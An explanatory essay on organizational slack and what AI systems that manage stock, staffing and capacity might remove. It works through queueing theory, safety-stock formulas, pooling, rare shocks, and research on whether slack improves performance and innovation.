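# What organizations lose when AI managers optimize away organizational slack

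## What is organizational slack, and what is an AI manager?

Organizational slack is the staff time, stock, money and capacity that an organization holds beyond the minimum it needs for its current output. Suppose five technicians repair a hospital group's elevators. The team costs $10,000 a week and can do 100 jobs in that time, but there are only 80 on average, so the technicians are idle a fifth of the time and each job costs $125. The group puts a software system in charge of staffing the team and instructs it only to reduce the cost per job. The quickest way is to cut one technician. The remaining four can do 80 jobs a week for $8,000, which lowers the cost per job to $100.

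In an average week, the hospitals lose nothing by having four technicians instead of five. But in a week with 95 breakdowns, five technicians would have finished the work, while four leave 15 elevators out of order. The hospitals might accept that a few times a year to save $2,000 a week, but perhaps not if one of those elevators serves an operating theater. The system can't tell these cases apart because it only has the cost per job, which stays at $100 either way.

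The system in this example is an AI manager, meaning any AI system that decides how an organization uses its stock, staff, capacity or money, whether or not a person approves each decision. The team's utilization, the share of its available capacity in use, rose from 80% to 100% after the cut.

### What counts as slack

Richard Cyert and James March popularized the term. Their 1963 book *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* treated a company as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and customers, each of whom has to get enough out of it to stay. Suzuki (2013), in *Organizational Slack, Structure, and Learning*, quotes their definition of slack as the gap between the resources an organization has and "the payments required to maintain the coalition". This definition includes wages higher than workers would have accepted and prices lower than customers would have paid, as well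 as idle technicians.

In 1981, the management scholar L. J. Bourgeois shifted the emphasis to the purpose of slack, calling it a "cushion of actual or potential resources" that lets an organization adapt to internal or external pressure and change its strategy. As Suzuki notes, this describes slack that managers use well. Defining slack as resources beyond the minimum needed for current output leaves open whether anyone uses them well, which helps when deciding whether to remove them.

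Bourgeois and a co-author, Singh, conceded in 1983 that the point of zero slack is hard to establish for a real organization, and they suggested tracking changes from year to year instead. The elevator team shows why. It needs four technicians in an average week, which makes the fifth slack, but it needs all five in the week with 95 breakdowns. A calculation that a team is 20% idle therefore depends on the period chosen for the average.

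The same 1983 paper sorted slack into three types by how easily managers can get at it, as Carnes, Xu and colleagues (2019) describe in *How Competitive Action Mediates the Resource Slack–Performance Relationship*. Available slack is the most liquid type, such as cash in the bank, which can pay for almost anything at short notice. Recoverable slack is already inside the operation as extra cost and takes some effort to get out. Examples are surplus inventory, spare machine hours, overhead staff and the technicians' idle time. Potential slack is what the organization could still raise from outside, such as a loan to a firm with little debt.

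An AI manager that runs a warehouse or a staff roster will mostly deal with recoverable slack, because that type appears as a cost every week, while an unused credit line does not show up in the cost per job. The types can partly substitute for one another, so a cut in one place does not necessarily leave the whole organization with less slack overall. A hospital group with plenty of cash, for example, might hire outside technicians in a bad week, if any are free. A cut can also shift the reserve to another organization. If a manufacturer trims its stock of parts, its suppliers may have to keep more.

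Several neighboring ideas need separating from slack:

- A buffer is slack that an organization holds against a particular kind of variation or disruption. Spare beds for the flu season are one. Safety stock, the inventory a firm keeps beyond expected demand because demand or supply may surprise it, is another.
- Redundancy is a second way of doing the same thing. A backup generator is both redundancy and slack, but a firm that buys half its parts from each of two suppliers has some redundancy without owning a single extra part.
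- Flexible capacity consists of people or machines that can switch tasks. Technicians who also service boilers might be busy all week and still cover a rush of elevator failures, provided the boilers can wait.

Waste is harder to distinguish from slack. A reasonable test is whether the resource would help under any conditions the organization might plausibly face, and whether that help is worth what the resource costs. A fifth technician with no training on the elevators that break down fails this test. Agency theorists, who study the conflict of interest between managers and shareholders, suspect that a lot of slack fails it too. Suzuki lists nice offices, excess pay for managers, and acquisitions unrelated to the business as their examples. They also worry that budgets and audits are poor at catching misuse, since managers have so much discretion over resources with no fixed purpose. Friedberg,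 in *Resilience and lean, just-in-time management*, describes slack as partly hidden reserves that people use to escape management's constraints. Such a reserve might be a perk, or it might keep a production line going when a delivery fails, and the two look much alike in the accounts for a year without disruptions.

### What slack is supposed to do

*The Importance of Slack for New Organizations Facing ‘Tough’ Environments* (Bradley, 2010) describes two traditions of thought about organizational slack. In one, slack makes organizations less efficient by letting them live with a bad strategy or structure. In the other, it helps the parts of an organization cooperate, provides resources for experiments and cushions outside shocks.

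Slack cushions an organization in good times as well as bad, according to Cyert and March. When money is plentiful, slack absorbs some of the surplus and keeps people's expectations from rising as fast as revenue. When money is short, the organization can draw on that reserve to keep meeting existing expectations.

Experiments need resources that nobody has claimed. When the budget is tight, a project with a remote and uncertain payoff will usually lose to current business, but slack lets it go ahead. Suzuki contrasts this "slack search", which no particular problem sets off, with the search for a fix that begins when results fall below target. Slack also reduces conflict. If every hour and every dollar is committed, each new proposal takes something away from a rival group, which will examine it closely. Two hospitals that both want a technician on Monday morning have less to argue about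 when a spare one is available.

Slack may also give people time to notice problems. In 1974, Miles, Snow and Pfeffer concluded from Edith Penrose's 1959 work on spare managerial capacity that a firm whose managers are fully occupied with present operations is unlikely to see new threats or opportunities, or to be able to respond to those it does see. Suzuki points to an opposite effect, in which an organization that can hide a poor quarter by drawing down its reserves misses its targets less often and so looks less hard for the causes of poor results. Both effects seem plausible.

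Researchers disagree about whether organizations with more slack perform better overall. *Slack Resources and Firm Performance* (Daniel, Lohrke and colleagues, 2004) pooled 66 studies and found that all three types of slack were positively linked to financial performance, but Carnes and colleagues still called the evidence "mixed" fifteen years later.

### Three kinds of AI manager

The oldest kind of AI manager is optimization software. People specify what to decide, what each outcome costs, and which limits apply, and the software computes the best answer it can find. For stock, this usually means forecasting demand and then calculating how much to order. In the version Amazon has described, which went live in 2020, forecasting models predict demand for each product, buying systems set the quantities, and placement systems spread the goods over hundreds of facilities. The software assigns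 a cost to storage space and to the flow of goods at every warehouse, and calculates stock levels from those costs. Amazon had moved from largely manual to automated planning some years before 2020.

Software of this kind can keep some spare stock. Amazon's scientists knew that forecasts miss and that suppliers' delivery times vary, so they built the system to handle both. When the problem given to the software includes uncertainty and a penalty for running out, the best solution normally includes some safety stock. But the software may remove slack that serves a purpose the problem leaves out.

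In the second kind, nobody writes the decision rule. A program learns it by trial and reward, a method called reinforcement learning, and the learned rule is a policy. Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *DeepStock*, report the largest case with public details. Since October 2025 a single learned policy has handled replenishment for all the products that Alibaba itself sells on its Tmall shopping site, more than 100,000 of them in about 20 main warehouses. During training, a neural network places orders in a simulation that replays past demand, receives a score, and adjusts. Left entirely free, such networks make obvious blunders, such as a large order for a product already in ample supply. The researchers therefore had the network set a target level of stock, with the order following from simple arithmetic:

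order = max(target − stock on hand and on its way, 0)

The policy reduced stock. Xie and colleagues compared its results in April 2025, after a major rollout, with a simulation of the previous system for the same month. Imported products spent an average of one day less in the warehouse and domestic products two days less, with no distinguishable change in how often products ran out. On an assumed inventory of 5 billion yuan, Alibaba estimated the reduction at 350 million yuan, or 7%, which saves about 13.3 million yuan a year in the cost of capital. As far as one month of data can show, the 7% was waste. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a policy trained on fixed delivery times may hold too little stock if real delivery times become highly random, but they take the good results in live use as a sign that the simplification does little harm.

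*AI in Inventory Management* (Gijsbrechts, Boute and colleagues, 2026) describes a gap between early enthusiasm for learned policies and the realities of using them in practice, so Alibaba's success should not be treated as typical of the field.

The newest kind of AI manager is the LLM agent, a large language model that receives instructions in ordinary words and then makes a long series of decisions, such as placing orders and setting prices. Most of the detailed evidence about these agents comes from simulations. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, each running 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days, with delivery delays, goods that expire and a shared warehouse. Four of the five did worse than a simple rule-based program for controlling stock.

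Combining a language model with optimization software can produce better decisions than using either alone. An appendix to *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) describes a case in which optimization software recommended ordering nothing because it counted 936 units as on their way. A language model reviewing the recommendation identified several shipments as long overdue, treated them as lost, put the real figure at 390 and ordered 210 more. *Ask, Clarify, Optimize* (2026) uses a language model to gather facts from the human manager through questions and pass them to an optimizer. Over 70 simulated scenarios, this beat a language model that calculated the orders by itself. One model working alone recommended that a shop with room for 80 units restock "up to 80" whenever its stock fell to 89 or below, a threshold higher than the shop's capacity.

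It is less clear how far businesses have handed real decisions to AI. In *Retailers bet on AI for supply chain, ‘smart’ shopping*, Gross (2026) reported in September 2026 that executives at Gap, Dollar General, Ulta Beauty and Kohl's had told investors about their use of predictive models and agentic AI. Walmart says agentic systems help it anticipate demand and decide where to keep inventory. In *AI Agents E-Commerce Saves Costs at Walmart, General Mills*, Cross (2026) claims that Walmart's replenishment agent works across its US stores with no human sign-off on individual decisions. The article relies on a software vendor's buyer's guide, so the claim needs better support. Cross also writes that mid-sized brands let agents reorder within set limits, which are meant to prevent runaway spending rather than the loss of too much slack.

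These are all decisions about stock. Cross describes customer-service software that costs $0.99 for each inquiry it resolves, compared with an estimated $6 to $12 for a person. The software does the work of staff but doesn't decide how many staff a firm keeps.

At Alibaba's scale, it is hard to see how people could check each order, since over a million combinations of product and warehouse need regular decisions. People still set the policy's target, and they can change how much weight it gives to running out versus overstocking. They plan to retrain the policy about every six weeks on the latest 90 days of data. Because people now decide the target instead of individual orders, a mistake in the target affects every order.

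### The target and what it stands for

A proxy is the measurable target that a system is given in place of everything its owners care about. Cost per job, for example, is a proxy for a well-run repair service. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) simulates online stores run by an LLM agent, which is "judged solely", according to its written brief, on the money it has at the end. Over-optimization means pushing a proxy so far that what the owners care about gets worse.

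Alibaba's proxies are more careful, but they also leave things out. Inventory theory would penalize the policy for each unit of unmet demand and each unit left over. Xie and colleagues explain that those penalties are hard to set in practice, partly because a firm cannot directly observe the demand it fails to meet. The company instead scores the share of days that end with a product sold out and the average time a unit sits in the warehouse. The first measure counts a sold-out day the same whether one customer or a thousand went without the product.

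The evidence so far is mixed. Alibaba's policy reduced stock, but the language model that spotted the lost shipments added some. We still need to know whether AI managers would remove slack that an organization has reason to keep, what the organization would lose if they did, and what would prevent it.

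## How does spare capacity absorb variation and shocks?

After a week with 95 breakdowns, the hospital group's four remaining technicians start the next week with 15 elevators still out of order. In an average week, they get as many new jobs as they can do, so they have no spare hours to catch up. The backlog lasts until a quiet week, and another busy week may come first. Five technicians would have time for 20 extra jobs in an average week, enough to fix the 15 elevators that week.

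Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows how much waiting a given amount of spare capacity prevents. The Danish engineer A. K. Erlang developed it in the early 1900s to work out how much capacity a telephone system needed.

### Why delays climb near full utilization

The simplest model has one team that takes jobs in the order they arrive. Breakdowns happen at random and independently of one another, and most repairs are short while a few are long. The result is a very short formula:

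mean time in system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

Capacity is the average number of jobs the team could finish in a day if it never ran out of work, and arrivals are the average number of new jobs a day. Time in system runs from when someone reports a fault until the elevator works again, so it includes the wait and the repair.

Suppose a smaller repair team receives 8 jobs a day. The table shows what happens at four levels of capacity. The last column is arrivals multiplied by time in system.

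| Capacity (jobs a day) | Utilization | Mean time in system | Elevators out of order, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 0.5 day | 4 |
| 9 | 89% | 1 day | 8 |
| 8.5 | 94% | 2 days | 16 |
| 8.1 | 99% | 10 days | 80 |

Cutting the team's capacity by a tenth, from 10 to 9, adds half a day to the average total time for a repair, while cutting it by less than a twentieth, from 8.5 to 8.1, adds eight days. The repair itself averages no more than about an eighth of a day, so almost all of the ten days at a capacity of 8.1 is waiting.

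Delays rise this steeply because a team can't store idle time. Technicians can't use the spare hours from a quiet Monday on a busy Tuesday, and the jobs they don't finish on Tuesday carry over to Wednesday. A team with plenty of spare capacity clears those jobs before the next busy spell, while a team with little is usually still working through them when it arrives.

At a capacity of exactly 8, the formula divides by zero and the queue has no stable average length. *Queueing Theory and Modeling*, Green's guide to using these models in healthcare, gives the example of an emergency room where 10 patients arrive each hour and each clinician can treat two. Five clinicians match the average demand, but the emergency room needs at least six because the queue would keep growing with five. Real queues don't grow forever because some people see the line and leave without receiving care.

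The same subtraction shows what a temporary surge does. Let arrivals rise from 8 to 9.5 a day for ten days, perhaps during a heat wave, and ignore random variation for the moment:

- With a capacity of 10, the team keeps up.
- With a capacity of 9, it falls behind by half a job a day and ends the surge with a backlog of 5 jobs. Once arrivals return to 8, it can clear one extra job a day, so recovery takes 5 days.
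- With a capacity of 8.5, the backlog reaches 10 jobs. The team clears half a job a day and needs 20 days to recover.
- With a capacity of 8.1, the backlog reaches 14 jobs and takes 140 days to clear.

Spare capacity therefore keeps the backlog small and then clears it quickly. Even the team with a capacity of 10 would see longer waits during the surge, because it would be running at 95% utilization and some days would bring more than 9.5 jobs. But it would have no lasting problem after the ten days.

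### How variability adds to the wait

Utilization is only part of the explanation. If a job arrived exactly every three hours and each one took exactly two hours, nobody would ever wait, even though the team would be busy two-thirds of the time. The British mathematician John Kingman published an approximation in 1961 that covers cases between perfect regularity and complete randomness:

mean wait ≈ [ρ / (1 − ρ)] × [(c_a² + c_s²) / 2] × τ

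Here ρ (rho) is utilization, written as a fraction, and τ (tau) is the mean time needed to do one job. Both c_a and c_s measure irregularity. c_a is the standard deviation of the gaps between arrivals divided by their mean, so it is 0 if jobs arrive at equal intervals and 1 if they arrive completely at random. c_s is the same ratio for job lengths. The formula gives only the wait before work on a job starts.

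When both ratios equal 1, the wait depends only on utilization and the length of a job. Technion's lecture notes *Non-Parametric Models of a Service System* suggest trying a few values. At 50% utilization, the mean wait equals the time one job takes. At 80% it is four times as long, at 90% nine times and at 95% nineteen times. At 95% utilization, the average wait would therefore be 95 minutes for a telephone service with five-minute calls and 19 weeks for a workshop whose jobs take a week. These figures are for a single server, and the approximation becomes more accurate as utilization approaches 100%.

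Some waits are also much longer than the average. Near full utilization, waiting times follow an exponential distribution, so about one wait in twenty lasts at least three times the mean. For the repair team with a capacity of 8.1, about one elevator in twenty stays out of order for a month or more.

Kingman's formula also shows how an organization could manage with less slack. Suppose the repair team starts inspecting elevators on a schedule, which makes its work more regular and halves both c_a and c_s. The middle term falls from 1 to 1/4. With a capacity of 9, the mean time in system drops from a day to a third of a day, which is shorter than the half day it would be with a capacity of 10 and irregular work. In this case the capacity for a tenth job would be waste, provided that the inspections work as well as assumed and don't use up the hours they save.

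### Why one utilization target does not fit every unit

Managers often like high utilization because it looks productive. Green writes that American hospitals and regulators long used 85% occupancy as a benchmark for whether a hospital needed more beds. Average occupancy at nonprofit hospitals was below 70%, which many people took as a sign of a large surplus, and the number of beds fell by almost a quarter in 20 years.

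An empty hospital bed may still be useful. In one worked example, a maternity ward admits an average of 14.8 patients a day, who stay an average of 2.9 days, so it needs about 43 beds on an average day. With 56 beds, about 4% of arriving patients would find none free. To reduce that to 1%, the ward needs 60 beds, which leaves 17 empty on an average day. Its occupancy is then 71.5%, far below the 85% benchmark.

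The right level of utilization also depends on size. In a large ward, one patient's early arrival and another's early departure are more likely to cancel out, so the ward can run fuller with the same risk of delay. Green applied this reasoning to 148 maternity units in New York State, using data from 1997. Of these, 117 had too many beds by a professional guideline of 75% occupancy, while 59 had too few to meet a standard that no more than 1% of patients should wait, so at least 28 units were in both groups. Only three of the 148 were large enough to run at 75% and still meet the 1% standard.

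The 1% standard is open to question because Green found only one publication that proposed a limit for maternity beds. If 10% of patients are allowed to wait, the number of units with too few beds falls from 59 to 30. Two units that exceeded the occupancy guideline had enough beds under this looser limit. An AI manager that enforced a uniform occupancy target could therefore add beds to some units that don't need them and remove beds from others that do.

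Yearly averages cause a similar problem. Occupancy at a 56-bed maternity unit in Boston ranged from about 68% in January to 88% in July. In Green's model, the chance of a delay is close to zero in January and about 25% in July, rising to over 65% on July days with 10% more arrivals than usual. Some beds that look surplus in winter therefore serve as a buffer in summer. The model estimates delays, not harm to patients, which depends on what staff do when the ward is full.

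### How much stock to hold

Nobody can repair an elevator before it breaks, but a firm can make or buy goods before customers ask for them. *Inventory-Time Buffers vs. Capacity Buffers Tradeoff in Project Production Systems* describes a principle from the factory researchers Wallace Hopp and Mark Spearman that some combination of inventory, capacity and time (meaning waiting) will absorb the variability in a production system. A firm that cuts both its spare stock and its spare capacity, without making supply or demand steadier, has in effect chosen to make its customers wait.

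The classic rule for sizing a stock takes its name from a newspaper seller, who must decide each morning how many copies to buy without knowing how many people will want one. Under the newsvendor rule, the seller should hold stock up to the point where

chance of meeting all demand = shortage cost / (shortage cost + holding cost)

Shortage cost is what the seller loses for each unit a customer wants and can't get. Holding cost is what each leftover unit costs.

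Suppose weekly demand for a supplier's elevator door motors is normally distributed, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. Each motor it fails to supply costs $90 in lost profit and goodwill, and each one left over costs $10 to store. One more motor is worth stocking as long as the chance of needing it times $90 exceeds the chance of not needing it times $10. The two are equal when the chance of needing it is 10%, so the supplier should stock enough to cover demand 90% of the time. That takes about 126 motors, with 100 for expected demand and 26 as a buffer.

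With no buffer, shortages and leftovers cost this supplier about $800 a week on average. With the cheapest buffer, 26 motors, they cost about $350. With a buffer of 80 motors, about three times as large, the cost is back to about $800, nearly all of it for storage.

For a product with this demand pattern, zero is the best buffer only if a shortage and a leftover cost the same. If a leftover costs more, as it might for fresh fish with a thin profit margin, the seller should stock less than it expects to sell. For most durable goods, running out probably costs more than storing an extra unit for a while, so keeping some buffer saves money.

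All of this depends on someone entering a realistic shortage cost, which Alibaba's researchers pointed out is hard to set. If the supplier's software used $10 instead of $90, it would recommend 100 motors and no buffer, even though its arithmetic would be correct.

When deliveries take several weeks, firms often use a second formula:

safety stock = z × σ × √L

L is the lead time, the number of weeks between placing an order and receiving it. σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the weekly forecast error, which measures how far demand typically strays from the forecast. The factor z depends on the firm's target probability of not running out during the lead time. It is about 1.65 for 95%, 2.33 for 99% and 3.09 for 99.9%.

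With σ at 20 and a lead time of four weeks, 95% protection requires a safety stock of 66 motors, 99% requires 93, and 99.9% requires 124. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds 31 motors, more than the 27 added by going from 95% to 99%, which is why few firms try to rule out shortages altogether.

The formula uses a square root because errors in different weeks partly cancel out, so four weeks of uncertainty need only twice the buffer of one week. They cancel less when a forecast that is too low one week is likely to be too low the next. *Safety stock calculation with heteroscedastic, autocorrelated and non-normal forecast errors* (Fernández-Palacios, Ceballos and Muñoz-Ocaña, 2026) examined 153 products at a consumer goods company that uses the formula. For about half of them, errors clearly persisted from week to week, with an average correlation of 0.35 between one week's error and the next. If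 that correlation fades steadily over the following weeks, a four-week lead time needs about 29% more safety stock than the formula gives, or 85 motors instead of 66.

### Ways to need a smaller buffer

Safety stock is proportional to σ, so the formula also justifies cutting stock when forecasts improve. If the supplier reduces its typical error from 20 motors to 15, it can cut its safety stock from 66 to about 49 without running out more often, because the other 17 covered forecast error that it has eliminated.

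Fernández-Palacios and colleagues achieved something similar without improving the forecasts, by measuring each product's forecast errors more carefully and sizing its buffer to match. In a simulation on the company's 2025 data, which they had held out for testing, average inventory fell by 9.9% and peak inventory by 19.1% compared with the company's current method. The share of demand met from stock showed no statistically significant decline, although the share of weeks without any shortage fell slightly. At least for these products, much of the old stock seems to have been poorly allocated.

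The saving is real only if the firm's estimate of σ is right. Suppose the supplier believes its typical error has fallen to 15 when it is still 20. It cuts the buffer to 49 motors, and its chance of running out during a lead time rises from 5% to about 11%. Because shortages are still fairly rare, it may take many order cycles before anyone can distinguish the increased risk from bad luck.

Information can also come directly from customers. A supplier that knows what its customers will need next week has less reason to keep stock in case they need something else. The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts expressed this idea in the title of a 1988 paper, *Communication and Inventory as Substitutes in Organizing Production*. *Customer-Order Information, Leadtimes, and Inventories* shows that advance warning from customers improves performance in exactly the way that slow deliveries worsen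 it. If the supplier's customers order a week ahead, its four-week lead time works like a three-week one, and the safety stock falls from 66 motors to 57.

The benefit can go to someone other than the firm that controls the information. *Intertemporal Demand Allocation for Inventory Control in Online Marketplaces* (2026) considers a platform that decides how to spread customers' orders among competing sellers over time. This shapes the sales history each seller uses for forecasting, and therefore how much stock it holds.

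Manufacturers have often reduced buffers by reducing the causes of variation and delay. *To Pull or Not to Pull* (Hopp and Spearman, 2004) reports that Toyota, the best-known case, cut the time to change over a large press from two to three hours in 1945 to 15 minutes by 1962 and, for some presses, three minutes by 1971. Toyota could then make parts in small batches soon before it needed them, so it had less reason to keep large stocks of them. American firms that adopted just-in-time production in the 1980s had mixed results, which Hopp and Spearman attribute partly to how much each site's managers had to work out for themselves. They define lean production as minimizing the cost of buffering variability, which allows for keeping some buffers.

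Toyota also lowered stock deliberately to expose problems such as slow changeovers or parts that didn't fit, and people then fixed them. An AI manager could cut stock in the same way without fixing the problems, since it may have no control over how a press works.

### Pooling and flexible capacity

A smaller shared reserve can often replace several separate ones. Suppose two hospitals each have a repair team that gets 8 jobs a day and can handle 9. Each hospital waits a day on average for a working elevator. If they merge the teams, the combined team gets 16 jobs a day and can handle 18, and the formula gives an average wait of half a day. If they also cut the combined capacity to 17, the average wait is a day again, but with half the original slack. The real gain would be somewhat different, because the formula assumes the whole merged team works together on one job at a time and ignores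 travel between the two sites.

Pooling stock also reduces the reserve a firm needs. If four warehouses with unrelated demand each keep a safety stock of 66 motors, they hold 264 in total. One central warehouse serving the same customers would need only 132, because high demand in one region will often coincide with low demand in another. A firm can also pool across products. A paint shop that mixes colors to order needs a reserve of white base rather than a reserve of every ready-mixed color.

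Flexible staff and equipment let units pool capacity without merging. Green compares a hospital that has 100 general beds with one that divides the same 100 among ten specialties. Patients at the second hospital will probably wait longer, since they may need a cardiology bed when only neurology beds are free. But specialization has benefits, such as shorter stays and fewer complications under expert nurses, which a hospital has to weigh against the longer waits. One compromise is to move some "swing" beds between units with different busy seasons.

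Spare capacity is hard to judge by looking at one department, because several departments may share it. An idle nurse trained to work in three wards is part of the reserve for all three. An AI manager that assigns the nurse's hours to a single ward might count them as surplus there and cut them, which would also remove cover for the other two.

### Events missing from the data

The formulas deal with variation that an organization has already seen and measured, but disruptions often fall outside that range. Pooling fails when the same event hits everyone. If demand rises in all four regions at once, the central warehouse needs as large a reserve as the four separate ones did. Queueing models usually assume that arrivals are independent, which Green considers reasonable overall, with exceptions such as major accidents and flu outbreaks. The assumption probably is reasonable for ordinary staffing,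 but it leaves out the days when a hospital would most need its spare beds.

Many models also assume that a firm knows the exact probabilities of different levels of demand. Aviv and Federgruen note in *Design for Postponement* that earlier research on delaying the final customizing of a product made this assumption. In those models, demand varies randomly from one period to the next, but the firm never has to revise its forecasts.

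Analysts sometimes exclude disruptions from the data they use to set stock levels. Fernández-Palacios and colleagues left out 2020 because the pandemic had caused extreme forecast errors. They also left out late deliveries, which accounted for less than 4% of the variation according to the company's own analyses. Both choices are defensible. Including 2020 would have increased the recommended stock in every normal year, at considerable cost. But the resulting safety stock isn't designed for another year like 2020, and a system that treated it as all the stock worth having would count any pandemic reserve as surplus.

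Rare events can be missing from an organization's records even if nobody decided to leave them out. An event with a 5% chance of happening each year has an 81% chance of being absent from four years of records, so an AI manager that learned only from those records would usually have no example of it.

Simple subtraction can still show what a shock would do. If a flood damaged 40 elevators at once, the repair team that can handle 10 jobs a day would clear the extra work in 20 days, the team that can handle 9 in 40 days, and the team that can handle 8.5 in 80 days. If illness instead cut a team's capacity by 1.5 jobs a day, the team with 10 would still have slightly more capacity than it needs, while the team with 9 would fall further behind every day until people recovered.

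Whether that protection is worth paying for depends on how likely a flood is. In the original elevator team, the fifth technician costs $2,000 a week, or $104,000 a year. At a 5% chance of a flood each year, the technician is worth keeping for that reason alone if the extra help would save the hospitals more than about $2.1 million in a flood. At a 1% chance, the figure is $10.4 million. Four years without a flood could easily happen at either probability, so the estimate has to come from engineers, insurers or longer records elsewhere.

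## Do organizations with more slack perform and innovate better?

In an average week, the five-person elevator team has one technician's worth of idle time. In queueing theory, that time is only protection against a bad week. But the technicians might also use it to work out why the same doors keep jamming, or they might take long lunches. Economists and management researchers have argued for about sixty years over which is more common.

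### The case that slack is waste

The economist Harvey Leibenstein used the term X-inefficiency for the gap between what a firm produces and what it could produce with the same people and equipment. Most economists at the time worried more about monopolies and tariffs, which send resources to the wrong industries. In *Allocative Efficiency vs. "X-Efficiency"*, Leibenstein (1966) collected estimates of the loss from this misallocation, which were often no more than a tenth of one percent of national income. The losses inside firms looked far larger. When International Labour Organization advisers reorganized factories in Asia, changing things like the layout and the pay scheme, unit costs often fell by more than 25% without new capital.

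Leibenstein's explanation was that people and firms don't work as hard or look for information as well as they could. Ignorance wasn't the whole problem, because when advisers returned to some of the factories a year or more later, the managers had gone back to the old methods.

Leibenstein conceded that these factories might not be typical. According to Perelman (2011), in *Retrospectives*, his article drew a "firestorm of criticism", with George Stigler at the forefront, because it attacked the assumption that firms minimize their costs. Some of Leibenstein's evidence also supports keeping slack. Experiments during the First World War and later showed that factories sometimes produced more in total after they shortened the working day from ten hours to eight, so the two free hours were not unused capacity in those cases.

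In *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, Jensen (1986) argued against letting firms keep spare cash. Free cash flow is what a firm has left after it funds every project that is worth more than it costs. Shareholders want that money paid out, but managers have reasons to keep it. They can use it to grow the firm, which gives them more power and usually more pay, and to fund projects without facing questions from outside investors.

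Jensen's main example was the oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, and by 1984 the ten largest oil companies had a combined cash flow of $48.5 billion. They kept spending heavily on exploration and development, even though the estimated return was 90 cents or less on each dollar. They also bought businesses they knew little about, as when Mobil bought a retailer and Exxon bought an office equipment company. Three mergers that helped force the industry to cut back earned shareholders more than $17 billion.

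Jensen's remedy was debt, because lenders can take a firm to bankruptcy court if it misses an interest payment, whereas managers can cut a dividend when they like. But debt also uses up money the firm might need in a bad year. Jensen wrote that very few heavily indebted buyouts had ended in bankruptcy so far, but that a thorough test would need another recession.

The definition of free cash flow also makes the theory hard to apply. If a reserve for bad years is worth more than it costs, it isn't free cash flow, and Jensen's argument for paying out cash doesn't apply to it. Somebody still has to decide how much of a particular bank balance is a useful reserve.

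### The case that slack pays for new ideas

Cyert and March's account of slack explains how a firm could have the resources to experiment, but not why it would want to. Malen (2015), in *Motivating and Enabling Firm Innovation Effort*, finds a motive in Edith Penrose's work. A firm has already paid for its idle people and machines, so managers feel pressure to find new uses for them, which cost almost nothing extra.

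Malen tested this on 2,231 US manufacturers from 2000 to 2014. Firms with more spare staff and equipment did more research and development for their size, and the link was stronger if they also had spare cash. But the amount of research a firm does is weak evidence of whether that research produced anything useful. The link could also come partly from how spare staff are measured, because researchers often compare a firm's staffing ratio with its industry's average. A company with a large laboratory may look overstaffed by that standard even if all its staff are busy.

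The best evidence that free time causes innovation comes from students. Agrawal, Catalini and colleagues (2018), in *Slack Time and Innovation*, studied 165,410 projects launched on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter between 2009 and 2015. In weeks when a city's top universities were on break, the number of new projects from that city rose by up to 45%. Breaks at engineering schools led to more technology projects but not more art projects, and breaks at art and design schools did the opposite. The number of new projects also rose on days when universities closed for snow, which students can't plan around.

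The increase was largest for projects of very high or very low value, while the number of mid-value projects fell. Agrawal and colleagues' explanation is that people give up less by spending time on a project during a break. People try weak ideas they would otherwise have dropped, but they also put more work into good ones and find it easier to meet teammates with other skills. Stricter screening seemed to help. After Kickstarter tightened its rules for two categories, top-value and team projects made up a larger share of launches there during breaks.

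It isn't clear how far this applies to employees. A university break gives many people several free days in a row at the same time, while a repair technician's idle time may come in half-hour gaps between jobs. Agrawal and colleagues think long, shared blocks of time matter most for complex projects. They point to Google, which has moved from letting individuals spend 20% of their time on their own ideas toward a program that frees whole teams for longer periods. If they are right, a scheduling system could destroy much of the value of slack by scattering it, even if the total amount stayed the same.

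Spare money may help less than spare time. Agrawal and colleagues describe Natividad's 2013 study of firms that received extra money from an unexpected success. The firms added more projects and tried unsuccessfully to repeat what had worked.

### Slack, profits and growth

Daniel and colleagues pooled 66 studies, containing 80 samples and 54,249 observations, and found a positive link between slack and financial performance. With that much data, chance is an unlikely explanation, but the direction of cause is much less certain. A profitable firm accumulates cash, borrows more easily and can tolerate some idle staff, so profits could create slack rather than result from it.

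If slack improves later performance, studies that measure slack before performance should find a stronger link than studies that measure both in the same year. Daniel and colleagues expected this pattern but didn't find it for recoverable slack (such as surplus stock) or potential slack (such as unused borrowing capacity). This weakens the case that slack causes better performance, though slack might still help within the same year.

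Some of the disagreement among studies may come from what firms do with their slack. Carnes and colleagues found that slack affects performance partly through a firm's competitive behavior. The mix of slack also matters. In *The organizational slack and performance relationship*, Marlin and Geiger (2015) grouped firms by their combinations of slack and found that firms with more slack performed better, but quite different combinations could perform equally well.

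Whether slack helps or hurts can depend on the goal chosen. In *An empirical analysis on the curvilinear relationship between slack and firm performance*, Argilés-Bosch, Garcia-Blandón and colleagues followed 1,453 US industrial firms between 1979 and 2009. They compared each firm with others in its industry and looked at its results a year later. The table gives their estimates for a firm near its industry's average. Each figure is the change in the result, in standard deviations, for one standard deviation of extra slack.

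| Type of slack | Return on assets | Sales growth |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory, relative to sales | −0.26 | +0.20 |
| Plant and equipment, relative to sales | −0.26 | +0.33 |
| Overhead, relative to sales | −0.35 | +0.08 |
| Current assets minus current liabilities, relative to total assets | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| Equity, relative to debt | +0.04 | −0.10 |
| Cash, relative to total assets | −0.08 | +0.07 |

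In every row, the type of slack was associated with either higher profits and slower growth or lower profits and faster growth. Argilés-Bosch and colleagues conclude that managers have to choose between profit and growth. Extra stock, for example, lets a firm fill unexpected orders but costs money to hold.

The growth figures in the top three rows may be partly an illusion, because those measures divide by the current year's sales. Take a firm that normally sells $100 million a year and holds $20 million of stock, a ratio of 20%. In one bad year it sells $80 million and holds the same stock, so the ratio rises to 25%. When sales return to normal the next year, they have grown by 25%, and the firm seems to have had extra stock and then grown quickly.

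A bigger problem for studying buffers is that the sample includes only firms with at least 20 years of data. This was reasonable for the researchers' purpose, because they wanted a stable group. But the comparison mostly leaves out any firms that went bankrupt for lack of a reserve, as well as any that failed because they were bloated.

### Is there a best amount?

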